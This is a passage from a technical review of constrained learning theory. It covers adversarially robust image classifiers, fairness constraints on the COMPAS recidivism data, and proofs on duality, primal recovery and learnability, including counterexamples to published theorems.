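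The usual remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images instead of clean ones. After 300 epochs, it had raised accuracy under attack up to fourfold but lowered accuracy on clean images. The constrained version minimises the loss on clean images while keeping the loss on attacked images at or below a level c, set to 0.1 or 0.4. The resulting classifiers were far more robust than the ordinary network and more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained ones. Constrained training took 2 to 5 times as many epochs as adversarial training. The test attack ran for 50 steps and kept the worst result of 10 restarts, which made it much stronger than the training attack, which ran for 5 steps with no restarts.

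This test is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. The comparison omits penalties with a well-chosen fixed weight, the method the theory is meant to improve on. The levels c also came from trial and error. The theorems assume fixed distributions Dᵢ, but PGD produces different images for every model it attacks, a problem the paper leaves to other work. The loss is also convex in the prediction, so the test does not cover the extension to non-convex losses.

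With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the dual variable rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. The network therefore trained almost entirely on attacked images at first and mostly on clean ones at the end, a schedule that a fixed weight cannot produce. Other researchers had already found that adversarial training early on can be enough to make a model more robust. However, the reported settings cannot have raised the dual variable to 200. With its usual parameters, Adam moves a variable by at most about three times its step size per update. At the larger of the two stated step sizes, 0.001, reaching 200 with one update per epoch would take more than 60,000 epochs.

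In a follow-up test, Chamon, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and Ribeiro continued training the constrained network on clean images alone. It became less robust, but remained more robust than a network trained on clean images from a random start. They conclude that some minima of the ordinary loss are more robust than others, and that the constraint guides training towards the more robust ones. It is also possible that the extra training had not yet undone the robustness gained under the constraint.

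The accuracies are dated. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports a clean accuracy of 93.02% for an ordinary ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, so even the unconstrained network of 2021 was weak. The standard test now allows changes of 8/255, about three times the ε of 0.01, and uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. The 98 models that Bunzel compares under these conditions average 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under attack, and the most robust reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. That model is a much larger network, but *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under the same attack for a ResNet18 trained with a fast method.

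### Rate constraints and the sigmoid

The fairness test involves a non-convex loss because it constrains the rate at which a classifier predicts reoffending. The loss is 1 when the classifier makes that prediction and 0 otherwise. If it predicts reoffending when its output is at least 0.5, outputs of 0.499 and 0.501 are almost the same, but their losses differ by 1. The loss therefore violates the Lipschitz assumption, and two models whose outputs are close on average can have very different rates. The loss is also flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient is zero and can't guide training.

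The remedy is to replace the jump with a sigmoid, the smooth S-shaped curve

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−az)),

where z is the distance above the threshold and a sets the steepness. Only step 1 uses the sigmoid. Step 2 needs no gradient, so it can use the true rates. Cotter and colleagues had introduced this division of labour, with a more complicated update for the weights. They proved that their random mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints. Its objective is nearly as good as that of the best model satisfying the smoothed constraints, which can be stricter than the true ones.

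Proposition V.1 relates the smoothed problem to the true one through a margin assumption. Suppose that, for every choice of dual variables, the models that minimise the smoothed and the true Lagrangian both keep every training record at least τ away from the threshold. Then the sigmoid differs from the true loss by at most 1 − σ(τ) on each record, and the minimiser of the smoothed Lagrangian comes within

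2(1 − σ(τ)) Σᵢ μᵢ

of minimising the true one. With a steepness of 8, a margin of 0.25 and dual variables that sum to 1, σ(τ) is 0.88 and the error is 0.24. If the margin is only 0.01, the error is 0.96, which is useless. A steeper sigmoid gives a better bound, but it is also flatter away from the threshold and so harder to train with.

The assumption is implausible for a classifier that is wrong about a third of the time, because some of its outputs will almost certainly be very close to 0.5. It is also stronger than necessary, since the proof averages the difference over all records and a few outputs near 0.5 would have little effect. A more serious limitation is that the proposition only fixes the inner minimisation. The bound on the duality gap still contains Mν, and M does not exist for a discontinuous loss. The feasibility half of Theorem 3 therefore holds for rate constraints, but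 the guarantee on the objective is incomplete.

### Fairness on COMPAS

The second test was to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. The classifier was a logistic model trained for 1,000 epochs on 80% of the records. A small neural network gave the same results. The constraint, a one-sided form of demographic parity, allowed the rate of positive predictions in each of four racial groups to exceed the overall rate by at most one percentage point.

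| | Actual rate in the dataset | Predicted, unconstrained | Predicted, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 45.5% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| African-Americans | 52.3% | 52.2% | 1.5 points above average |
| Caucasians | 39.1% | 24.07% | 39.8% |

Accuracy was 68.5% without the constraint and essentially the same with it, but the constraint changed which group benefited from the errors. The unconstrained model predicted reoffending far too rarely for Caucasians and at about the actual rate for African-Americans. The constrained model did the reverse, so the false negatives (people who reoffended although the model predicted they would not) shifted from Caucasians to African-Americans.

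The 1.5 points exceed the limit of 1 by half a point, but the theory allows an excess of up to ζᵢ on new data. For a group with 2,500 training records and a class of VC dimension 10, ζᵢ is about 0.19 by the paper's formula, or 19 percentage points. With roughly 600 African-Americans in the test set, the half point could also easily be due to chance. Someone who needs the limit to hold on new data would have to train with a stricter limit and then check that the original one holds.

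The coefficients of the logistic model show how it met the constraint. Being African-American raised the estimated odds of reoffending by almost 30% in the unconstrained model, but lowered them by 40% in the constrained one. This reduction offsets other inputs that are correlated with race, such as a large number of earlier offences, since 69% of the people with many were African-American. As a result, two people with the same record but different races can get different predictions. The constraints Chamon and Ribeiro used in 2020 were meant to prevent this kind of dependence, in that case on gender, so a model that satisfies one definition of fairness may violate the other. Chamon and Ribeiro had warned that models trained under constraints are not necessarily fair, and that the choice of constraints can be a source of bias.

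Agarwal and colleagues describe two known flaws of demographic parity. A classifier can satisfy it by being accurate for one group and guessing at random for another, as long as the rates of positive predictions match. It also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups' true rates differ. On COMPAS, a perfect classifier would predict reoffending for 52.3% of African-Americans, 6.8 percentage points above the overall rate, and so would break the limit. Equalised odds avoids both flaws by comparing only people with the same true outcome, but it relies on the recorded outcomes being correct. In COMPAS these are based on arrests, and Chamon, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and Ribeiro suspect that the way the data was collected partly explains the difference between the groups. If so, a classifier that perfectly predicts the records would reproduce that bias and still satisfy equalised odds.

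## 2024–2026: from the optimal value to one model that meets the constraints

Primal recovery means getting one feasible, near-optimal model from a solution of the dual problem. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* acknowledges that Theorem 2 does not ensure this. For the feasibility part, the paper claims in Theorem 1 that some minimiser of the Lagrangian at the optimal dual variables meets every constraint up to the sampling error.

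### Where the feasibility proof breaks

The two-constraint class used to illustrate splicing shows the difficulty. Model A exceeds the first level by 0.2 and stays 0.2 below the second, and model B does the reverse. Both have objective 0, while model C meets both constraints with objective 1. At dual variables (1, 1) the Lagrangian is 0 for A and B and 0.6 for C. The dual value cannot exceed 0 in this class, so (1, 1) is optimal. The minimisers of the Lagrangian at (1, 1) are A and B, and each violates one constraint, even though their excesses, (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2), average to (0, 0), which satisfies both.

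When all the dual variables are positive, they maximise the dual function exactly when some weighted average of the minimisers' excesses, which are the function's slopes, is zero. Rahimi and colleagues state more generally that, without convexity, dual information determines an averaged vector of constraint losses, but not the losses of any model a learner could return. They add that this is why Agarwal and colleagues return a random mixture of classifiers.

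The proof in Appendix C of the 2023 paper is by contradiction. It assumes that every minimiser violates some constraint, replaces negative excesses with zero, and averages the resulting vectors. A's vector becomes (0.2, 0) and B's becomes (0, 0.2). No weighted average of these is zero, so the proof concludes that the dual variables were not optimal. But the slopes of the dual function are the original excesses, including the negative ones, and these do have a weighted average of zero. The contradiction therefore does not follow when there are two or more constraints. Appendix D repeats the step for sample averages. The step is sound with a single constraint, because an average of positive numbers is positive, and the conclusion also holds whenever the minimiser is unique.

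The three models are a counterexample to this step but not to Theorem 1, because the class is too coarse to satisfy Assumption 4. The objectives of A and C differ by 1, so their predictions must differ by at least 1/M, as must those of B and C. Some weighted average of A and C is then at least 1/(2M) away from each of the three models, so Mν is at least 0.5. Assumption 4 requires a model with a margin larger than Mν, and C's margin is only 0.2.

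A finer class does contradict the theorem's feasibility claim. Each model in it outputs two fixed numbers, p and q, each from 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. The constraints are p ≤ 0.5 and q ≤ 0.5, and the objective is the amount by which p + q falls short of 1, or zero if it does not. These losses are convex and do not depend on the data, so the sampling error is zero. If the distance between two models is the sum of the differences in p and q, then M = 1 and ν = 0.1, and the model (0.05, 0.05) has a margin of 0.45. All the assumptions hold. At dual variables (0.5, 0.5), which are optimal, the Lagrangian is half the distance between p + q and 1. Its minimisers are the models with p + q = 1. Neither number can be 0.5, so the larger is always at least 0.55. Theorem 1 implies that some minimiser has no violation, but the best one violates a constraint by 0.05. The violation is small because the grid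 is fine, so a correct guarantee on the constraints needs a term that depends on ν.

### Near-feasibility from a rich class

Elenter and colleagues supply such a term by comparing the trained model with φ⋆, the solution of the same problem over a convex set of functions. They assume that the losses are convex in the prediction and the objective is strongly convex. The Lagrangian over functions then has only one minimiser, so no averaging is needed. At the optimal dual variables, that minimiser is φ⋆, which is feasible. A model class that comes within ν of every function should approximately have this property.

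Their Theorem 3.1 says how closely. Take any minimiser over the model class at optimal dual variables. Each of its constraint losses differs from that of φ⋆ by at most

M [1 + κ(1 + Δ)] √(2mMν(1 + S)/s).

Here m is the number of constraints and s measures how strongly the objective curves. S is the sum of the optimal dual variables for the problem over the model class, and Δ is the larger of S and the corresponding sum for the problem over functions. κ grows when the problem is badly conditioned, for instance when two constraints nearly coincide. The bound holds for every minimiser, so it applies to whichever one training finds.

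The square root makes the bound weak in practice. With two constraints, ν = 0.01, and M, κ, s, S and Δ all equal to 1, the bound is about 0.85, and reducing it tenfold requires a ν a hundred times smaller. The theorem also requires smooth losses, constraints whose derivatives at φ⋆ are linearly independent, and a stronger form of strict feasibility. It uses true averages, so it doesn't account for sampling error. Its convexity condition excludes rate constraints. A companion result for the algorithm adds terms for the step size and inexact training. It applies to the iterate with the highest dual value, which may not be the last.

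The experiment trained a two-layer network on COMPAS and limited how much changing a person's recorded gender or race could alter its predictions. After accuracy had settled, about halfway through training, each constraint but one was violated in 30–45% of iterations, and at least one was violated in 85% of them. Stopping at an arbitrary iteration would therefore usually give an infeasible model, but the violations were small. The last model was similar in accuracy and fairness to one drawn at random from the iterates, and increasing the network's capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten. The theorem predicts this trend, which is better evidence for the theorem than the size of the bound.

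### A quadratic term in the Lagrangian

Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, change the Lagrangian instead of relying on the richness of the class. Their augmented Lagrangian, a construction from the 1970s, adds a quadratic penalty to the usual linear one. A constraint with excess e and dual variable μ contributes

μe + αe² if e ≥ −μ/(2α), and −μ²/(4α) otherwise,

where α > 0 is a second weight. With both dual variables at zero, only violations count. In the class with two constraints, A and B then have an augmented Lagrangian of 0.04α each, while C stays at 1. Once α exceeds 25, C has the lowest value. The dual value rises from 0 to 1, which equals P⋆, and the minimiser is the feasible model.

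Strong duality in this form requires only continuous losses, an objective bounded below, a closed parameter set, and a compact set of near-feasible parameters with a good objective. Finite optimal weights require much stronger conditions. The losses must be twice differentiable in the parameters, which allows sigmoid networks but not the common ReLU networks, whose slopes jump. The gradients of the active constraints must be linearly independent at the solution. The Lagrangian must also curve upwards in every direction that the constraints leave open, but large networks often have flat directions, in which the parameters change and the losses do not.

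Under these conditions, the solution of the constrained problem on samples is one of the minimisers of the augmented Lagrangian. With high probability it exceeds each level by at most ζᵢ, and its objective differs from P⋆ by at most

(2 + Δ)ζ̄ + Amζ̄²,

where Δ and A are the largest linear and quadratic weights needed by the true problem and the sampled one. The approximation error ν has gone, so Boero and colleagues conclude that the problem is PACC learnable and not merely near-PACC learnable.

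That conclusion needs Δ and A to stay bounded as the sample grows. The conditions guarantee finite weights for each sample, but not a single bound that holds for all samples, whereas in the ordinary dual problem a margin of ξ keeps the dual variables below B/ξ. In the two-model example from 2021, the sampled problem gives an objective 1/16 too high at every sample size, so a bound of this form can hold only if the weights grow without limit as ζ̄ shrinks. The theorem does not cover this example, because a class of two models has no gradients, but differentiability alone does not keep the weights bounded.

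The advantage for training is clearer. If the dual variables approach the optimum of the augmented problem, with some margin in α, the models become feasible in the limit. If the dual variables also stay bounded, the objectives approach the optimum of the sampled problem. A user can then keep the final model without averaging or random draws. On COMPAS, the share of predictions that changed with gender was 7.6% for the ordinary method's last model and 1.5% for the augmented method's, which was also slightly more accurate. A random draw from the ordinary method's iterates did about as well as the augmented method. Both methods used the same step size for the dual variables. A smaller one might have helped the ordinary method, since large steps cause oscillation. Rahimi and colleagues object that users must also tune α, and that large values make the training problem ill-conditioned.

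### Constraints at almost every data point

In *Everywhere Learning*, posted in June 2026, Boero, Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro return to the 2020 theory's pointwise constraints, which must hold with probability one. Each data point z has its own dual variable λ(z).

A finite sample can easily miss the points that determine the solution. One example in the paper minimises (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x between 0 and 1. The true solution is θ = 0, with objective 1, but a finite sample only requires θ to be at most the smallest sampled x. If x is uniform, the smallest of a million samples is typically about 0.000001. If the probability of values below x shrinks like e^(−1/x), it is typically about 0.07, and the objective is wrong by about 0.14. The error can shrink as slowly as 1/log N with N samples, so no sample size is large enough for all distributions, even though ordinary averages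 converge at the usual rate.

The reason is that the optimal λ(z), which measures how much the point z matters for the optimum relative to the probability of sampling it, is infinite at x = 0 in the example. If λ never exceeds γ, the dual value computed on samples is within 2ζ₀ + γζ of the true one, where ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors of the objective and the constraint loss. A user can enforce this limit by clipping every dual variable at γ. This is equivalent to letting individual points violate the constraint with a penalty of γ per unit of violation, so a smaller γ makes learning easier but weakens the requirement.

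For networks, whose class is not convex, the paper gives two guarantees. Both assume convex losses, so the non-convexity they cover is that of the class. The solution of the sampled constrained problem satisfies the constraint except on a set of probability ζ_I, the sampling error of the violation rate. Its objective is within 3ζ₀ + γζ of P⋆, plus a duality-gap term that depends on ν. Solving that problem directly is usually impractical. For the dual problem, the paper claims the same bounds for at least one minimiser, but with the duality-gap term replaced by the larger of itself and

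−(1/N) Σₙ λₙ × (excess at point n).

At the optimum of a convex problem, every term in this sum is zero, because each constraint either holds with equality or has a dual variable of zero. This property is called complementary slackness, and the sum measures how far the model departs from it. The analysis does not bound the sum. Its value after training is informative only together with the violations. For example, with dual variables (1, 1), model A's two products are 0.2 and −0.2, so the sum is zero even though A violates a constraint.

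The experiment trained a classifier to predict whether a given workflow, in which several language-model agents divide up a programming problem, would solve it. The problems came from MBPP and HumanEval, which made up much less of the data. Relative to ordinary training, the constrained method with clipping at γ = 1 lowered the loss on HumanEval by 11.2% and raised accuracy by 10.0%. On MBPP the loss rose by 41.1%, but accuracy fell by only 0.7%. Without clipping, the constrained method kept the loss below 1.5 on nearly all test records, which means the classifier gave the correct label a probability of at least 22%. The constraint thus removed the most confident mistakes, though a record with a loss below 1.5 can still be misclassified.

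### Duality needs a large class, learning a small one

None of these three papers proves primal recovery for non-convex losses in the unaugmented dual problem. Rahimi and colleagues address this case, starting from a conflict in the 2021 argument. Closing the duality gap by splicing requires a decomposable class, such as the set of all measurable functions. Because a spliced function can jump at any point, a decomposable class contains functions of arbitrary complexity. Learning from samples requires low complexity, so such a class is not learnable. Neural networks of a fixed size are learnable, but they are not decomposable.

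Theorem 1 splits the two roles between H and its closed convex hull H̄, with ν as the distance between them. For non-convex losses, however, ν cannot be small if H has low complexity. Suppose two models in H differ by 1 on average. If we weight the inputs by how much the models differ, we can divide them in half in infinitely many ways, so that each division also halves both parts of every other. Splicing the models along each division, with one model on each half, gives infinitely many splices, any two of which are 1/2 apart. If, for each splice, H has a model within ν of it, those models are at least 1/2 − 2ν apart. A class with bounded predictions and finite VC dimension (strictly, the equivalent for real-valued predictions) cannot contain infinitely many models at least a fixed positive distance apart, so ν must be at least 1/4. In general, ν is at least a quarter of the largest average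 difference between two models. With ν = 0.01, as in the earlier numerical example, no two models could differ by more than 0.04 on average. Convex losses do not have this problem because they do not require decomposability.

Rahimi and colleagues solve this by letting the class grow with the data. They use a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a set of functions built from copies of a basic shape such as a Gaussian bump, with a norm that is larger for rougher functions. This space is not decomposable, but with a suitable kernel it comes arbitrarily close to every function in a decomposable space. Because the losses are continuous, it therefore also has zero duality gap. With n samples, the learner searches only the ball of functions with norm at most Qₙ. This radius grows without limit but more slowly than √n, so the complexity of the ball, of order Qₙ/√n, still tends to zero.

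The value of the empirical dual problem then converges to P⋆ with no residual error, assuming bounded Lipschitz losses, a strictly feasible function and a non-atomic input distribution. Convergence can be slow. With Qₙ = n^(1/4), the complexity term is about 0.1 for 10,000 samples and 0.01 for 100 million. Under a further condition on how well functions of small norm can approximate the optimum, the sample size needed for an error of ε grows at best like 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes at least 16 times the data instead of the usual four.

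An error can remain for the model itself. The closure-realization gap compares the averaged excess vectors that are slopes of the true dual function at its optimum with the excesses of individual minimisers. It is the largest distance from any of these averages to the closest minimiser's excesses. The same calculation for models A and B at (1, 1) gives 0.2, because the average (0, 0) differs from each model's excesses by 0.2 in the worst entry. The gap is zero if the dual function is differentiable at the optimum, since all minimisers then have the same constraint losses. This happens, for instance, if almost every input has a single prediction that minimises the Lagrangian. The gap is also zero in the decomposable space, where a splice can realise any average.

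With enough data, the learned model violates each constraint by at most this gap plus ε. Its objective exceeds P⋆ by at most a constant times the gap, plus ε, where the constant is inversely proportional to the margin ξ. When the gap is zero, the class is PACC learnable. Rahimi and colleagues also construct a problem with a gap of 1/4 in which two kinds of minimiser tie. A learner that returns the wrong kind violates the constraint by exactly 1/4 in the limit. That result depends on Qₙ growing slowly. If Qₙ grew faster, the learner could imitate splices and reduce the violation.

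The result relies on a recovery assumption with two parts. The true Lagrangian must have a minimiser at the optimal dual variables, and the minimisers on samples must come arbitrarily close to each true minimiser as the data grow. Even the first part is strong, because when the gap is zero it implies that minimisers of the Lagrangian come arbitrarily close to solving the constrained problem. The paper gives a general test for the second part only when each input has a single best prediction, in which case the gap is zero anyway. For positive gaps, it gives one example, checked by hand. Rahimi and colleagues call the assumption the only one "a reader is entitled to be suspicious of".

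Their definition of learnability explicitly lets the required sample size depend on the distributions. They argue that the earlier guarantees do this implicitly, through the margin ξ. They also prove that in their setting no single sample size works for all distributions, even without constraints.

This criticism can be partly answered within the 2023 framework. For a fixed margin ξ, one sample size brings the sampling part of the error in Theorem 1 below a given level for every set of distributions that leaves at least that margin. The impossibility result comes from the unlimited capacity of the kernel space, whereas a network of fixed size has limited capacity. Rahimi and colleagues also describe the residual error of earlier work as one of feasibility. The 2023 definition confines this error to the objective, although the grid of models above shows that the constraints are not entirely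 free of it. Finally, the bound on the constraints in Theorem 3 needs neither decomposability nor a recovery assumption if the user accepts a randomly drawn model.
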